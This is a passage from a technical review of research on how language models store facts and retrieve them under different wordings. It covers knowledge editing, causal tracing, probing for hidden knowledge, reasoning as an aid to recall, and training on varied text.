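An edit that works under every wording also doesn't show that the model had only one record of the fact. The edit may have replaced a single record, but it could also have added a signal strong enough to outweigh several. If separate records each give "Paris" a 3-point lead over "Rome", an edit that adds 10 points to "Rome" whenever "Eiffel Tower" appears in the prompt will change every answer while leaving the old records intact.

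Hase and colleagues tested the link between location and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer. They then applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, since it achieves half the possible increase.

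Editing did not work best in the layers where tracing finds a fact, although it should have if editing works by replacing a stored fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were very slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

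This result partly reflects how well ROME worked. Its average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they found much the same when they used paraphrases to measure success, and when they tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. On average across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

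Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change facts by editing layer 6. Meng and colleagues' traces contain a similar mismatch within the subject's name. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the important token was "Mitsubishi", although ROME would edit at "Electric".

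Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, but not where changing the weights would best alter the answer. Saynova and colleagues later made the same distinction. Researchers therefore can't confirm that a model stores a fact in a particular place just by editing that place and seeing the answer change. The evidence comes from two models with at most 6 billion parameters and from short English prompts, so the link between tracing results and editing success could be stronger in other settings.

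In the n-gram experiments, the updates overrode the original facts. Cai and colleagues left all of LongCat's original weights unchanged and added their updates on top, and the model gave the new answers under nearly all wordings. When they switched off the updates for a fact (about five entries on average), the edits no longer worked on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where they had succeeded, and on average the model again preferred the original answers, as expected if the original weights are intact. Someone who saw only the edited model's answers could easily have concluded that the old facts were gone.

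An edit can also hold under every paraphrase because it is too broad. Ye and colleagues edited facts with MEMIT and then asked about a different relation for the same subject. An equivalent test would be to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome and then ask who designed it. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the edited answer beat the correct one in 70% to 75% of these cases, compared with 18% to 21% when the question kept the relation but changed the subject. Much of the edit had evidently attached to the subject as a whole rather than to the particular fact.

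A model that associates "Rome" with any mention of the Eiffel Tower will pass most paraphrase tests, since every paraphrase names the tower. CounterFact's main check for unwanted changes would not detect the problem because it covers the locations of other things, such as the Louvre. An edit can therefore score well on both tests without being specific to the tower's location.

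## Is a fact still stored when one wording fails to retrieve it?

If a model says the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, it may never have learned the tower's location, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it for that question. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but only in the second could the model have a stable representation of the fact despite giving inconsistent answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish the two cases using only models' answers, which let them include commercial models whose weights are not public.

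### Encoded facts and recalled facts

The researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten tasks for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The table gives shortened versions of the ten tasks for this fact.

| Task | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The start of the band's Wikipedia article, up to "along with bassist" | Encoding |
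| Question in context | Much the same text, then a question about the bassist's name | Encoding |
| Direct question, two phrasings | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Recall |
| Reversed question, two phrasings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Recall |
| Multiple choice, four versions | Each direct or reversed question with four possible answers | Recognition |

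Each model responded to every task eight times, with random sampling. It passed a task if more than half of its gradable responses were correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counts as recalled (the paper's word is "known") only if the model passes all four direct and reversed questions. The researchers tested encoding without letting the model reason first, because reasoning might let it work out an answer it had not stored. They tested recall both with and without reasoning.

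These are the results for six of the 13 models, as percentages of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled directly | Encoded and recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
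| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The strongest models tested encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. However, 26% to 34% of all the facts were encoded but not recalled directly. In the Gemma family, this share rose from about 13% in the smallest model to 40% in the largest, so the larger models had stored many more facts but could not reliably retrieve a large share of them.

Obscure facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

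### No average effect of phrasing

Calderon and colleagues found that the phrasing of a question made no detectable difference. One phrasing of each question reuses words from the Wikipedia text, while the other is closer to what a user might type. They compared the two in 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without reasoning and four pairs of tasks (direct and reversed questions, each in open and multiple-choice form). None of the tests showed a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests.

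This is evidence against a simple version of the wording-bound hypothesis. If models could retrieve these facts only through the source's wording, they should have done better when a question repeated it. But both phrasings name the same people and bands, so the result is weaker evidence about rewordings that change more of the sentence.

The tests also compared overall success rates, which can be equal even when many individual answers change. Suppose a model passes 1,600 of the 2,150 questions under each phrasing. It could pass 1,400 under both, another 200 only under the first and a different 200 only under the second. Success would then depend on the phrasing for 400 facts, or 19% of the total. Even a test that matches the results fact by fact, such as McNemar's, would find no effect, because it detects only whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other.

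GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA also stayed steady because gains and losses cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues compared its original answers with the most common result among each question's paraphrases. Of the questions it had originally answered correctly, 11.3% were no longer correct, while 7.2% of the others became correct. The result changed for almost 9% of all questions, but accuracy moved by 0.1 points.

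Two other features of the WikiProfile tests could hide smaller effects. A question still passes if rewording it reduces correct responses from eight to five. The correction for multiple tests is also strict. If only one of the 104 comparisons reflected a real difference, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0001 to count as significant. The study is therefore good evidence that neither phrasing is much better on average, but it does not report how often the two give different results for the same fact.

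### How the definitions widen the gap

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model has at least one success out of two, but as recalled only if it has four out of four. They argue that one success under favourable conditions is enough to suggest storage, whereas knowledge should not depend on phrasing or direction.

The definitions are reasonable, but they create a gap even when all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose a model passes each of the six tasks independently with probability 0.9. The chance that it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. The chance that it passes all four recall questions is 0.9⁴, or 66%. The model would seem to have failed to retrieve a third of what it had stored, although it was equally good at every task. Real results are not independent, so this effect does not explain the whole gap, but it does mean that the 26%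 to 34% figure is not the failure rate for an ordinary question.

Much of the gap also comes from reversed questions, which are not paraphrases. GPT-5 passed both direct phrasings for 82.9% of encoded facts, both reversed phrasings for 74%, and all four for about 65%. With direct questions alone, the share of encoded facts that it failed to recall would be about 17% instead of 35%. The lower figure is more relevant here, though it still includes facts that GPT-5 missed with only one of the two phrasings.

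### Is a reversed fact stored at all?

For 40% to 50% of the facts that the larger models failed to recall, they failed only on reversed questions. With multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions but cannot always retrieve it in reverse.

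Multiple choice doesn't establish this, because it supplies the answer. When the band "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can recall that Bobby Paterson was its bassist and match him to the name in the question, using only the forward association. The encoding tasks also test only the forward direction. The researchers left out reversed versions because the context often contains the answer.

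Other studies suggest that the two directions of a fact can be stored separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that let models answer reversed questions. Distances between hidden states and linear probes suggested that even these models stored the forward and reverse directions as distinct entries. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training only on forward statements leaves the weights needed for the reverse association at zero. A model that fails a reversed question may therefore have nothing stored in that direction.

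### Could the context give the answer away?

The encoding tasks have a weakness too. The model sees a median of 100 words of source text before the answer, and it might guess the next name from that text. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by having another model select answers that were hard to guess. The smallest Gemma model passed an encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so most were not obvious from the text. But a larger model could be much better at guessing. Researchers could measure this with articles about events after a model's training data ends, because every success would then have to be a guess or an inference.

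A model that has memorised the article's sentence about Bobby Paterson word for word could also pass by reciting it, even if it has stored nothing it could use to answer a question. The wording-bound hypothesis predicts this kind of success. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) makes a related argument that models store facts from training separately for different tasks. If so, completing an article and answering a question could depend on different records, and a wrong answer might mean that one of those records is missing.

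Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a much smaller hint, only the first token of the correct answer. They tested 16 open models on three sets of English questions and considered only answers with at least two tokens, so that the hint could not be the whole answer. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

Even one token of an answer can be enough for a model to guess the rest. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess "Paris". Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions that had the same type of answer, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. For the Olympics question, this would be like comparing "P" with "L" for "London". The model had initially assigned the two tokens about the same probability, and the correct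 one was not among its leading candidates.

The four models tested this way continued more confidently after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They had therefore stored something relevant to at least some of these questions. If they performed at chance whenever they did not recognise the correct token, they recognised it in only about 20% to 33% of cases. These cases were difficult, however, because the researchers had excluded questions where the correct token was already among the model's candidates.

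### Correct answers that a model never gives

Researchers can also look for stored facts in the hidden states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q, they take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

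The score can come from the model's output or its hidden states. If the hidden states give a higher K than the output does, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Their example has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When they scored each answer by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would give it, "BMW" came first and K was 3/8. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as the score, K was 5/8. A linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and answer ranked all eight pairs correctly.

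They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers came mainly from sampling each model 1,000 times per question. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on the model's output. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

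For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one in about one in six of them, or 9% of all questions. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. With 50 different incorrect answers, for example, a random ranking would put the correct one first 2% of the time.

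The probe might also have benefited from differences in how the answers were written. The added answers were well-formed names from a database, while random samples can include odd or incomplete names, which a probe may learn to score lower whether or not they are correct. Adding well-formed wrong answers from other questions would test for this. The hidden state also comes from a prompt that already contains the answer, so it can show that the model identifies "Volvo Buses" as correct, but not that the model retrieved the name from the question alone.

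Hidden knowledge by itself does not show paraphrase invariance either. The formal definition averages K over all paraphrases of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question to limit costs. They therefore compared different ways of reading a model's response to the same prompt. The probe might rank "Volvo Buses" first for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" but "BMW" first for "Who makes the Volvo B58?" Mahaut and colleagues found this kind of instability, with a probe's score for one fact sometimes changing greatly between paraphrases. To test invariance, researchers would need to rank the same candidates under several wordings, including some that the model answers correctly and some that it doesn't.

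### Success under one wording or under all

Faghih and colleagues compared wordings, but only through the models' answers. For each question, they recorded whether a model was correct under at least one paraphrase and whether it was correct under all of them. They use the first measure to estimate what the model has stored and the second to estimate what it can reliably recall.

| Model and question set | Original wording | At least one paraphrase | All paraphrases |
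|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% |

GPT-4.1 could answer about half of the SimpleQA questions under at least one wording, but only a quarter under every wording. As with WikiProfile, part of this gap comes from comparing success on any wording with success on all of them. Testing more paraphrases would widen the gap even if the chance of success with each one stayed the same.

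The "at least one" figure also includes lucky guesses, which may be more common than Faghih and colleagues argue. They reason that such guesses are rare because a question about a city has thousands of possible answers, but models don't choose evenly among them. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer has a 3% chance of guessing it under each wording. If the guesses were independent, eight wordings would produce at least one correct answer 22% of the time. That is close to GPT-4.1's result on SimpleQA, where it answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 20.4% of the questions it had not answered correctly at first. Its guesses under different wordings are probably not independent, so luck should account for less than this calculation suggests.

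By a stricter measure, "correct" was the most common label among the paraphrases for 7.2% of the questions that GPT-4.1 had not answered correctly in their original wording. A model with a 3% chance of answering each wording correctly would almost never be right that often on one question. In most of these cases, the model had probably stored the fact, or at least a reliable shortcut to the answer, and the original wording had failed to retrieve it. The share of stored facts among the original failures may be higher, since some facts could be retrievable under only one or two wordings.

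### Reasoning as an aid to recall

If a fact is stored but hard to retrieve, a model might find it by writing out some reasoning before it answers. In the WikiProfile study, models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall directly. Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

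Reasoning recovered less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that it mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. The comparison is rough for the best models, because Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts. The low recovery rate could also reflect difficulty, since facts that a model has not encoded are likely to be more obscure. The models trained to reason also became more consistently correct across the eight responses, which is further evidence because it would not happen if reasoning only made their answers more varied. Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, were more often correct at least once but less often correct every time.

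*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why this works on questions with no steps to work through. It tests two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. Replacing the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length gave 26.2% accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. But no amount of filler raised accuracy as much as real reasoning did.

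The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had listed, except that Birendra was the tenth. It again answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Some of the benefit may come from elimination, because a list of the first nine kings rules out nine wrong answers.

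False facts in the reasoning can make a correct answer less likely. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because harder questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different responses to the same question.

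These recoveries are good evidence that a model can store an answer that a question fails to retrieve directly. They are weaker evidence that the answer was present in the hidden states when the model first read the question. In the Nepal example, the model may have retrieved Birendra's name only after listing the earlier kings, which gave it a much more helpful prompt.

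## How does training make a fact retrievable under many wordings?

The text from which a model learned a fact may affect whether a question retrieves it. This is hard to test in ordinary models, because a well-known fact can appear in the training data in thousands of forms, including the test question itself. Researchers have therefore trained models on facts whose wording they control.

### One sentence per fact

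In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) ran an early test of this kind. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in blanks, on 100,000 sentences of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O", where S is a person and O is a place. They included the second set so that the model could not succeed by linking each person to a single place. The model memorised 98% of the sentences.

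Accuracy stayed high after small changes to the birth sentences, at 95% with an added ellipsis and about 90% with an exclamation mark. It fell to 35% for "S, who is from O", 32% for a question and 20% for "S is from O". The "from" wordings are loose paraphrases, since someone can be from a place without being born there. Accuracy tended to be lower the further a sentence pattern's average hidden state was from the original's (correlation −0.68).

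Fine-tuning on 5 to 50 facts in the new wording was enough for good results when the wordings were more similar, while less similar wordings needed up to 500. Those examples covered at most 0.5% of the facts, so the model must have already stored the rest. A model that had not first learned from ordinary text did much worse on new wordings. Earlier experience of English evidently helped the pretrained model use a fact it had learned in another wording.

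### A hundred thousand invented biographies

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her childhood home (Princeton), university (MIT), major (communications), employer (Meta) and place of work (Menlo Park).

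They trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters only on these biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer questions, but the answers about the second half had to come from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model could recite the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Varying the biographies solved this problem, while larger models, up to 1,350 passes through the data and many different fine-tuning settings did not. The last column of the table comes from a probe, described below.

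| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about test people | Birth city readable before the first attribute |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.7% | 6% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% | 45% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% | 58% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% | 100% |

Shuffling sentences without rewording them helped more than rewording them in a fixed order, so the text before a fact matters as well as the number of wordings. A single random order per person did not help (4.4%), so the model needed several versions of each person's biography.

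### Why a model can recite a biography but not answer a question

Suppose the model is learning to predict "Meta Platforms" in Anya's biography, after text that gives her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Training rewards the correct next token regardless of which of these clues the model uses. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, which makes 13.4 million combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with someone else. The model can therefore learn that a person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works at Meta without linking the name Anya Briar Forger to Meta.

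This is enough to recite the biography, because the date and city always come before the employer. But the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name. The birth date is an exception because it directly follows the name, and the model correctly answered 33% of questions about it. If the sentences come in a different order each time, the employer sometimes precedes the date and city, so the name is the only clue that always comes before it.

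The probes support this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict all six attributes from the final layer's hidden states at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, all six attributes were almost perfectly readable before the first of them appeared. (Shuffling inflates the 58% in the table somewhat, because the birth city is itself the first attribute in about a sixth of shuffled biographies.)

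A second set of probes received only the person's name as input, and their accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. Repeating the full name in place of "she", with no other change of wording, also made the birth city easier to read early on, raising the figure for single biographies from 6% to 52%.

The probes also slightly adjusted the model's input vectors, so the states they measured were not entirely unaltered. But the same adjustment was allowed for every model, so this is still good evidence that varied text changed the internal representation as well as the answers. Both hypotheses about storage can therefore be right, because a fact can be tied to the words around it after training on a single text and to its subject after training on varied texts.

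### Learning wordings from other facts

A model can learn to retrieve a fact it has seen in only one wording if it sees other facts in several. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. After fine-tuning on questions about celebrities alone, accuracy for the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Probes again showed that the attributes had become more closely tied to the names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

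It also worked to include questions about half of the people in the training data from the start. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% with a single biography per person. In both cases, the model seems to have learned from data about some people how to store or retrieve facts about others.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these two possibilities more clearly in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries, one using only statements and the other using five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y."

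| Prompt about a new capital | Trained first on statements | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Neither copy had seen the last four prompts in training. The copies differed sharply in the second row, but the benefit was narrow. Both mostly failed on "X's capital is", the most ordinary paraphrase in the table. The copy trained on statements succeeded mainly when a prompt ended like the training sentence. Across 15 prompts that shared one to four final tokens with that sentence, average accuracy rose from 2% to 97% as the overlap increased.

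Jang and colleagues traced the failures to the hidden state just before the answer. When they replaced this state in the list prompt ("- Capital of X:") with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Using the state from a statement about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%). That state could not have supplied the right capital, so the model must already have stored the fact. Earlier training on five forms also made the states for the two prompts more alike in the later layers.

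They then showed that these states matter during learning. While training one copy of the model on the usual statements, they shifted its hidden state before each answer towards the state that another form of prompt would produce. They removed the shift after training, and the model's accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without the shift and 10.0% after training with random shifts. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because changing the representation during training changed which prompts later retrieved the facts.

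The experiment used small models and short, artificial sentences. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 60.3% on the list prompt after training on statements alone, so a model's pretraining may provide some of the same practice.

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that even facts learned by rote can become retrievable under new wordings. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorise invented facts with a meaningless token in place of the relation, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then fine-tuned it for one pass on half the facts, using one ordinary wording per relation. Accuracy on ten other wordings rose from 36% to 76%. The model's states for the meaningless token also became more similar to its states for these wordings, with cosine similarity rising from 0.58 to 0.71, while their similarity to states for unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50.

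The test was lenient, since the right name could appear anywhere in 50 tokens of output. The average probability of the correct answer under the new wordings rose only from about 0 to 0.17. Still, more repetition during memorisation led to better results later, which seems to contradict the biography experiment. The results probably differ because "Gene Finley [X]" contains no birth date or city for the model to rely on. To memorise the sentence, the model has to link the name to the answer, and fine-tuning then only has to connect a new wording to that link.

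### Repetition without variety

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) separated the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. They trained four-layer models on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens placed inside sequences from one to nine of ten templates. Each fact appeared about equally often in total, however many templates were used. They then tested the models on each fact in the templates where it had not appeared.

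In two of the three setups, facts that had appeared in only one or two templates were hard to recall in new ones, and longer training did not fix this. In the third, the answer was always at the same position, and low variety only delayed recall in new templates. Models also took longer to learn facts that appeared in many templates. After about 3,000 training steps, a moderate number of templates worked best, but after 16,000 steps the models with more variety had caught up.

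The difference between the models was in the layers before the output layer. When Behnia and colleagues retrained only the output layer of a high-variety model on low-variety data, the model still recalled facts in new templates. Retraining the output layer of a low-variety model on varied data barely helped.

A lack of varied wordings in training may help explain why Haller and colleagues found that topics with lower perplexity were not reliably more robust to altered text. Perplexity measures how predictable a phrasing is, not how many wordings of a fact the model has learned from. A model trained on one biography per person predicts those biographies very well but fails most questions about them. However, Haller and colleagues did not count wordings, and their alterations included damaged text, so this is only one possible explanation.

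Evidence from natural training data does not separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in OLMo's training data strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, but frequent facts probably also appear in more wordings. The same problem affects a comparison by Elazar and colleagues, in which RoBERTa models trained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens had consistency scores of 29.8%, 31.5% and 50.6%. A better test would compare facts that appear equally often in OLMo's data but in different numbers of wordings.

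Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with 20 million invented people and models of up to 1 billion parameters, but the text is still artificial. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides more realistic documents, which resemble web pages but contain invented facts, and suggests repeating the biography experiments on them.

Developers also rewrite training text for real models. *AFCS* (2026) describes recent methods that turn web pages into questions and answers or clearer prose, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) notes that some developers rephrase fact-heavy text several times. If the biography results carry over to these models, rewriting should make facts easier to retrieve. However, neither source compares the internal representations of models trained with and without rewritten text.

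### Training a model to agree with itself

Another approach is consistency training, which rewards a model for responding alike to different versions of an input. Elazar and colleagues tried it on BERT-base in 2021. For each pair of paraphrases, they penalised the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities, q₁ and q₂, using

Σ (q₁ − q₂) ln(q₁/q₂)

where the sum covers all candidate answers. If one wording gives "Paris" 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.72. If both wordings give "Lyon" 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, it is zero, although the answer is wrong.

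The researchers trained BERT on three relations and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts that BERT got right under every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Extra training on the sentence patterns, without the penalty, raised consistency to 60.9%, about half of the total gain. When the researchers used the penalty without ordinary language training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a model learned to answer "Yes" to everything until the researchers added a term for accuracy.

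Newer methods also aim to make answers consistent. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward each answer for its similarity to the answers given to other paraphrases. The models can consult retrieved documents, so their answers could become more consistent without any change in how they recall stored facts. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to paraphrase a multiple-choice question and check that they would still choose the same option. This extra reasoning step could make answers more consistent even if the model is no better at retrieving the fact from the original wording. None of these methods directly trains a model to represent paraphrases alike.

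Some training targets internal states. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) builds on a method that matches hidden states and adds two more, one for activations inside the MLP blocks and one for attention. But it compares plain prompts with the same prompts surrounded by added text, rather than comparing paraphrases of factual questions. Using such a method on paraphrases would make the chosen states more alike by design, but similar states can still produce different answers.
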